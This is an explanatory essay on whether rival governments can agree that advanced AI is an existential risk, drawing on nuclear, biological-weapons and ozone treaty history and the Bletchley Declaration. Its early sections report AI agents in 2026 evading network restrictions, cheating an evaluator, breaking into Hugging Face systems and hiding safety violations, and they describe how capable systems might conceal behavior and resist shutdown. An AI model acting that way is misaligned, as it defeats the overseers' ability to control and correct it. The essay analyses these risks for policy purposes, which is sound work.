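# Can governments with conflicting interests agree that advanced AI is an existential risk?

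## The claim, the interests at stake and what would count as agreement

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI poses such a risk, and since 2023 governments have faced calls to treat it as one. Those governments compete over trade, military power and AI itself, but they have met at a series of summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Many of them have signed statements about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is hard to tell whether these governments have agreed that AI is an existential risk, because the statements differ widely in what they cover and a government can have many reasons for signing one.

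### How people could lose control of AI

The claim is that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take away humans' ability to decide their own future. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and computer hacking. If such a system worked toward a goal that nobody meant it to have, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, which could lead to either outcome.

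The middle step, loss of control, is when AI systems act against human intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments called for at Bletchley, lists three conditions for it. A system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm, such as permission to run code or move money.

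A model could develop the propensity to disobey that the condition describes even if nobody intended it, because developers do not write its goals down line by line. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. The score may be a poor measure of what they wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

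A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak AI system but could become hard to remove from a very capable one, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and nobody interferes. A system without malice could still conceal its behavior and resist shutdown, because both would help it reach its goal.

In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. Between May and July 2026, however, AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) in cybersecurity training and tests at the AI company OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the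 Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which consists of 40 experts from all regions. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, its co-chair, stated that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together in a real system. People did stop the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents is little evidence that people could stop more capable ones. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the report and the panel are not wholly independent sources.

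Misuse is a different danger, in which a person intends the harm and uses AI as a tool, as when a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen. Experts generally worry about both dangers, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and either could in principle be existential. A government can hope to contain misuse by keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them, and may see no contradiction in building those models itself. But if its own developers could lose control of the models, winning the race to build them offers no protection.

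Present harms such as fraud, discrimination and fake intimate images happen every day to identifiable people. An existential AI catastrophe has never happened, so governments have to decide how much to spend on that danger without statistics from past cases. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave societies exposed.

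### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has given 10 to 20%, but he has also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

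Surveys of larger groups give lower figures, and for a less severe event. In May and June 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring forecasting survey, asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median chance by 2030 was 1%. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The two groups almost certainly had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. An estimate of 10% therefore tells a minister little unless it specifies the event and the time period.

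Some prominent researchers reject this line of thought. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which engineers test software, and called such incidents "totally preventable". The UN panel agrees that the immediate lesson is about neglected security. But it disagrees with LeCun about the agents themselves, because it thinks current training can lead them to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they have done, and that a better sandbox would contain this tendency without removing it.

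The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes an earlier step in the argument. He argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His position became harder to defend during 2026, when, as Axios noted, frontier models became much more autonomous, better at hacking and more useful for AI research. Still, fast progress does not by itself show that people will lose control of later systems, and a government that wants a respectable reason to doubt the risk can find one.

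### What governments want from AI

American policy under President Donald Trump aims to preserve American companies' lead in AI. An August 2026 technology strategy, which Tucker (2026) analysed in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military*, combines support for innovation with the aim of deterring China. In late September, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new label covers AI in general, not superintelligence in Newport's sense. *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that a four-member Super Intelligence Force now coordinates Washington's AI efforts. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the group, which includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super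 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Even Americans who take the dangers seriously tend to weigh restraint against the contest with Beijing. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called a September discussion *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

China's leaders want to catch up in AI, and a 2017 State Council plan set 2030 as the date for world leadership. American export controls on advanced chips have hindered that effort since October 2022. China's leaders also want to help write the international rules, preferably through the United Nations, where developing countries hold the majority. At home, they want AI that doesn't weaken the Communist Party's control of information, and rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese official who calls for controllable AI may therefore be thinking of censorship as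 well as the risk of humans losing control of AI.

The European Union has gone furthest with binding rules. Some forecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought the earliest plausible trigger for a government restriction on a model's release would be powers under the EU's AI Act that are due to take effect in August 2026. The United Kingdom has no comparable law and has focused on hosting talks and on testing models through its AI Security Institute. Both want the growth that AI may bring, and neither wants to import all its AI from the United States or China.

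Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have influence and some AI capacity, but no developers on the scale of the American or Chinese leaders. They rely on models that foreign companies build and foreign governments can withhold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* records that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An ally that loses access has a strong reason to care about it, and a reason to want a say in any rules the larger powers make. Convening scientists is one way to gain that say. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

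For many developing countries, the more immediate danger is being left out of AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their volume, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety with inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. Governments in this position have reason to scrutinize safety rules, because a licensing scheme that only rich companies can afford to satisfy would shut out their own developers, even if that was not its purpose.

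### Four kinds of instrument

A declaration is a political statement by governments that creates no legal duty and usually doesn't need parliamentary approval. Ministers can therefore agree on one at a two-day meeting, and their successors can drop it without breaking any law.

A voluntary commitment is narrower and more practical. A company or government promises to do something specific, such as testing a model before release, and relies on its reputation to make the promise credible. The weakness is that whoever makes the promise often decides what it means. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that an American accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

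Governments can also create an institution, a standing body with a task and staff. One example is an AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks for a government. Another is the UN scientific panel, which the General Assembly established by resolution in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence, and its brief on the Hugging Face incident made no recommendations. Institutions keep working between summits, but a government can withhold the money an institution needs without ever renouncing it.

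A treaty binds its parties in international law, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires them to carry it out in good faith while it is in force. Signature alone is often not enough, since many treaties take effect for a state only after ratification. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Negotiations may take years, and most treaties on dangerous weapons let a party withdraw after giving notice. A binding treaty can also demand less than a voluntary promise, since it may require only an annual meeting, while a promise to halt a large training run could cost a company billions.

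### Measuring a text

Readers can tell little about a text's content from its legal form, so it helps to place each text on two scales. One is strength of wording, meaning how grave a danger the signatories name. The examples are invented.

| Strength of wording | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Risks | "Advanced AI brings great benefits and also risks." |
| Catastrophic harm | "Frontier AI could contribute to disasters that kill many thousands of people." |
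| Loss of control | "People may become unable to correct or stop AI systems that act against human intent." |
| Extinction | "Advanced AI could cause the extinction of humanity." |

Loss of control ranks above catastrophic harm because a society can recover from a terrible accident if its people are still in control. A sentence such as "some experts fear extinction" does not reach the top of the scale, since the signatories would be reporting an opinion without adopting it.

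Strength of obligation is how much the signatories take on.

| Strength of obligation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Naming a problem | "We recognise that frontier AI may endanger the public." |
| Promising work on it | "We will form a joint group to study these dangers and publish its findings within a year." |
| Accepting a costly limit | "We will stop companies on our territory from training models above an agreed size." |
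| Accepting verification | "We will admit the other parties' inspectors to our data centres to check that limit." |

Verification means any way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. It ranks highest because rivals seldom trust each other's word, and because inspection may expose a government's secrets.

A text can recognise an existential risk without committing governments to reduce it, and the reverse is also possible. Heads of state could declare that AI may end the human race and promise to do nothing about it. Two rivals could cap training runs and open their data centres to inspection in the name of "strategic stability", reducing the danger without agreeing that it was existential. Anyone who asks whether governments can agree should therefore say which kind of agreement they mean.

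### Whether an agreement lasts

The three tests of an agreement's durability are whether it survives changes of government, whether its institutions keep working, and whether it still affects what governments do when complying goes against their other interests.

A change of government tests the agreement only when the new leaders had no part in the old policy. Until then, the agreement is untested. Institutions have to be judged by their funding and work rather than their names, since a body can lose its budget without being renamed, or continue testing the same models under a new name.

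Compliance that goes against a government's own interests is the hardest of the three to observe. If a government promises to fund safety research that it was going to fund anyway, keeping the promise proves nothing about the agreement. Better evidence would be officials keeping to a limit they signed even though a domestic company wants to release a profitable model and a foreign rival is about to catch up. Such cases are rare, and governments make many of the relevant decisions in secret.

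### Why a signature and a belief can come apart

A government can sign a joint statement without accepting that advanced AI is an existential risk. Drafters often choose words loose enough for each delegation to interpret in its own way, so "serious risks from AI" can mean runaway systems to one minister and fake videos to another. Signing may also bring the host's goodwill or a part in writing the next text. Support for a scientific institution is no better evidence of belief. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts take the extinction of humanity seriously, but a disclaimer says their findings do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work. The British and Indian ministers mention neither extinction nor loss of control in their forewords.

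Leaders may equally accept the danger but refuse to sign an agreement, because they dislike the forum or some unrelated clause, or doubt that rivals will keep their word. Suppose a president believes that unrestrained AI development has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and that if her country alone held back, others would carry on and the chance would fall only to 9%. Her country would bear the full burden of restraint for a reduction of one percentage point, and would hand the lead to people she trusts less. She might refuse to sign even though she is more frightened than many of the leaders who did. Now suppose she could verify that her rivals would hold back as well, and that the chance would then fall to 2%. The same view of the technology would now give her a strong reason to sign.

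Officials within a government also seldom all share one view. Those in the science ministry who negotiate a declaration may take the risk of extinction seriously while those in the defence ministry consider it a distraction, so the government's signature may reflect only the view of the ministry that ran the talks.

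## 1946 to 1987: earlier agreements between rivals over catastrophic dangers

Rival governments have several times had to decide whether to give up something valuable because of a danger they shared. In 1946 they failed to agree on control of the atomic bomb. Over the next four decades, many of them accepted limits on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The results varied widely. Governments have almost stopped making the ozone-destroying chemicals. The Soviet Union, however, signed the ban on biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

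### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up on certain conditions. He told the other delegates that the choice was "World Peace or World Destruction", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the supply of uranium, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. He argued that this would make cheating easier to spot, because anyone else who handled bomb material would plainly be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out what each national laboratory intended. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The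 United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the whole system was working.

The idea of an authority came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a State Department plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Baruch made the plan stricter by adding the punishments and the ban on vetoes, and by insisting on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. After the survey, the Americans would have known how much uranium the Soviet Union had, and could have withdrawn having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to making a card player show his only two cards before his opponent decides whether to keep playing.

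Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Whichever order they chose, one side would be vulnerable in the meantime, and neither trusted the other enough to accept that.

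Inspection was nearly as hard. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information about Soviet weapons work without seeming a mortal threat to Moscow. The Soviet position softened, at least on paper. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 30 December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority, which left the veto over punishment as the main dispute, according to Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, a report for the New York Herald Tribune. The commission adopted the American plan that day by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further.

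The veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act despite a veto, even by going to war. The bigger obstacle was that leaders feared the bomb less than they feared being without it. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. American officials wanted theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and many expected to keep the monopoly for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

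### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Afterward, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted some kind of agreement. Their governments had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but the talks had stalled over inspection because seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Early in 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year at suspicious sites. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would be spies, would allow three.

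The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without entering their territory. In 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific had collected debris from the first Soviet bomb. The treaty has no inspectors or penalties, yet none of the three tested another weapon in the atmosphere in the decades that followed.

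The three nuclear powers that signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave up little, because they could go on developing weapons underground. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963. France and China were still building their arsenals and had more to lose, so they refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty's preamble mentions radioactive contamination and the arms race but not human extinction, although Kennedy had told the United Nations in 1961 that war could "put an end to mankind".

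Kennedy also feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The Soviet Union disliked that prospect for its own reasons, above all the possibility of a West German bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty preserved an advantage that Washington and Moscow shared, whereas Baruch's plan would have preserved an American one, at least for a time.

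The states without nuclear weapons therefore had to be persuaded. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had tested a device before 1967. Every other state that joins promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check that its civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The preamble refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war", which comes close to describing an existential danger. But the five nuclear powers set no date for giving up their own weapons, and India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

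Inspections were only one reason countries complied with the treaty. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own bombs, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, to stop work that could have led to one. After India's nuclear test in 1974, countries that sold nuclear equipment also began to coordinate their export controls. There were serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Nine states are now known or believed to have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though nobody can say how many would have them without the treaty.

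### The Biological Weapons Convention

The states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. No government defended such weapons in public. The preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" but does not mention extinction.

The United States had practical as well as moral reasons to give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield and largely unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want to show poorer states a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. It was therefore easy for the United States to promise to give up weapons it no longer wanted. The negotiators knew that other countries would find this promise very hard to check. A laboratory that grows anthrax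 for a vaccine needs much of the same equipment as one that grows it for a bomb.

The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and the Western governments accepted a convention without them. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused might hold a veto. The Soviet Union exploited these weaknesses even though it was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that formally look after the treaty. Within about two years of signing, it had created Biopreparat, an organisation that made weapons behind a civilian front. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and they had no way to check under the convention.

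In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet germ weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had presumably complied because they had little use for germ weapons or feared the disgrace of having them. Those motives did not restrain a government that wanted the weapons and was willing to lie. Diplomats spent six years trying to add inspections to the treaty, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger commercial and defence secrets and still miss violations.

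### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation, as Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) recall. Factories used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and CFC producers disputed the danger for years. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned drastically every southern spring. The readings were so strange that the team first suspected its instruments, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026). NASA's archives held similar measurements that software had marked as errors. Industry resistance collapsed within two years, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

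The Montreal Protocol let governments act on incomplete evidence and adjust later. When they signed it in 1987, scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. The first version only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but it also required regular scientific reviews and allowed the parties to tighten the limits. Measurements from aircraft soon tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs.

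Countries and companies still had conflicting interests. European producers resisted deep cuts. American firms had already lost the spray-can market to a domestic ban in 1978 and didn't want to face further limits alone. A worldwide limit could also create a market for replacements, which DuPont, the largest producer, was well placed to sell. China and India had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators.

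The protocol dealt with these interests partly by threat and partly by payment, which the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* calls a "stick-and-carrot approach". Parties could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, and because the first members included all the major producers, staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got later deadlines and a fund, created in 1990, to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

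The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, announced in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because the gases last for decades. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but long-term recovery remained on course, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions from chemicals used to make other products,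 together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check them against measurements of the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped soon after the discovery. The method still has gaps, and measured levels of another gas, HFC-23, still don't match what countries report. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties could not agree on how to set up more monitoring stations. They did agree on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

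The Montreal Protocol does best of the agreements here on the three tests of durability. It has kept its members and its funding through many changes of government, and it has changed what large industries make. Its negotiators achieved this without calling the danger existential. The protocol refers to "adverse effects" on human health and the environment, which in practice meant skin cancer, cataracts and damaged crops.

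### Do treaties usually work?

Four famous cases are a poor sample, since people remember treaties that succeeded or failed spectacularly. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They pooled the results on a common statistical scale, using the 82 better studies for the main analysis.

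*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. It found no measurable benefit for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime affairs. The paper also compared four features that drafters can include: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was associated with better results.

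This finding fits Montreal, which had trade restrictions, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. It fits the test ban badly, because the three original parties kept that treaty even though it has no penalties. The finding may also overstate the effect of penalties, since governments may accept them mainly when they already intend to comply. And statistics cannot easily capture the main purpose of a nuclear treaty, which is to help prevent a war that has never happened. A null result for security treaties as a group is weak evidence about any one of them.

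In the review, studies that measured a treaty's effects from signature found larger effects than those that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour through social pressure. If so, a declaration with no legal force could do some good. It is also possible that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

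### Why AI is a harder case

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international chemical weapons watchdog, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that humanity has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The precedents are somewhat encouraging, but AI lacks several features that made the successful agreements possible.

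Private companies build most advanced AI, while states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Private companies also made CFCs, but DuPont could replace its product with another that did the same job. An AI developer that gives up its most capable model has no obvious substitute to sell. AI also has far more uses than bomb-grade uranium, so limiting it may hurt hospitals and software firms as well as armies. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but they see no such plateau for AI, so a country may never reach a point where it has enough.

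Verifying an AI agreement looks more like verifying the ban on biological weapons than the atmospheric test ban, because software is easy to copy and hard to see. Some researchers in Hatz's review think inspectors should focus on the advanced chips that large models need, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. That might work for large training projects. But chips give off no radiation, and once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training.

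Some differences from 1946 could make agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed. Stalin could reasonably expect a Soviet bomb to make him safer, whereas rivals in AI share an interest in preventing loss of control, provided they believe it could happen.

Governments may not have long to reach agreement on AI. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The scientific evidence on AI can change within months. Bengio and colleagues published their cautious assessment in February 2026, less than half a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

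Governments also have no agreed way to measure the danger from AI. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and scientists could measure the ozone layer year after year. For AI, governments have expert forecasts, which vary widely, and tests of what particular models can do. Regulators sometimes treat the computing power used to train a model as a rough guide to its risk, but as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less. A limit on computing power that seems strict when governments agree to it could therefore be far too loose a few years later.

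## 2023: the Bletchley Declaration

The claim that AI could cause human extinction reached most governments in 2023, and it came partly from the people building the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories professors from Chinese universities and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

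The organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The short text proposes no law, limit or institution, so people who would have disagreed about what to do next could still sign it. It ranks at the top of the scale for wording but at the bottom for obligation, because it committed no government to anything.

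### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

Seven weeks later, on 18 July, Britain used its month as president of the UN Security Council to convene the Council's first debate on AI. The transcript, *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023), shows how much the experts and the diplomats differed.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that ignoring them would be a dereliction of duty. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI development to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion" and pointed out that nobody had standards for testing frontier systems. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences giving his personal view,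 went furthest, saying that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He argued that people had not found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses and had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them.

Few of the governments took this up. Mozambique came closest, proposing that states negotiate a treaty on AI if "credible evidence" emerged that it posed an existential risk. Albania's ambassador mentioned warnings about the future of civilisation but attributed them to people who were "more alarmist". The American representative talked about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but not loss of control. He added that no state should use AI to censor or repress people, a remark presumably aimed at China among others.

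China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke more directly about control than the American did. He wanted to stop the technology from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". But he also criticized developed countries for forming "exclusive small clubs" and holding back other countries' technology. Russia's representative called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. Brazil and Ghana preferred to discuss the matter in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The meeting closed after about two hours without adopting a text.

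### Britain invites China

Britain told the Security Council that it would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set out his reasons at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) read out the extinction statement but placed a complete loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious, and because leaders could not ignore such a warning from the developers themselves.

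Sunak had other motives. He said leading on safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, and promised not to "rush to regulate". According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance. Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and proposed an international panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

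Sunak's decision to invite China angered part of his own Conservative Party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him that "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by what it agreed at such a summit. She thought the security concerns that had led Britain to decide to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should also have ruled out an invitation. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, a Conservative member of parliament who had pushed for a tougher policy on China, disagreed with them about the invitation. He said the Chinese might "see what everyone is up to" and then go their own way, but that it was wrong to shut them out before the conversation had begun.

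Sunak answered that a serious plan for AI had to at least try to include every leading AI country. This was hard to dispute if he meant what he had said about losing control of AI, because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Britain too. Truss's objection had more force for a government worried mainly about hostile states using AI. On the day of his speech, Sunak could not be sure that the Chinese delegation would attend.

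### The wording

Ministers agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. The first three paragraphs of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) cover the benefits of AI and risks to such things as privacy, fairness and human rights. In the fourth, on frontier AI, the governments warn that the most significant capabilities of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They trace the risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people meant it to do. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

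By including the word "unintentional" and problems of control, the governments conceded the scientists' argument that a frontier model might do catastrophic damage even if nobody wanted it to. A text only about terrorists and criminals would have been easier to agree on, since no government openly sides with them.

The declaration does not, however, contain the words "extinction" or "existential", or the phrase "loss of control". An "issue of control" could be an AI system that nobody can shut down or a customer-service chatbot that ignores its instructions. The text also does not specify who would suffer the catastrophic harm, or whether they could recover. Its wording is tentative, with risks that "may arise" and "potential for" harm. Some journalists overlooked this caution. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic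 risk "to humanity", a much stronger claim than the declaration makes.

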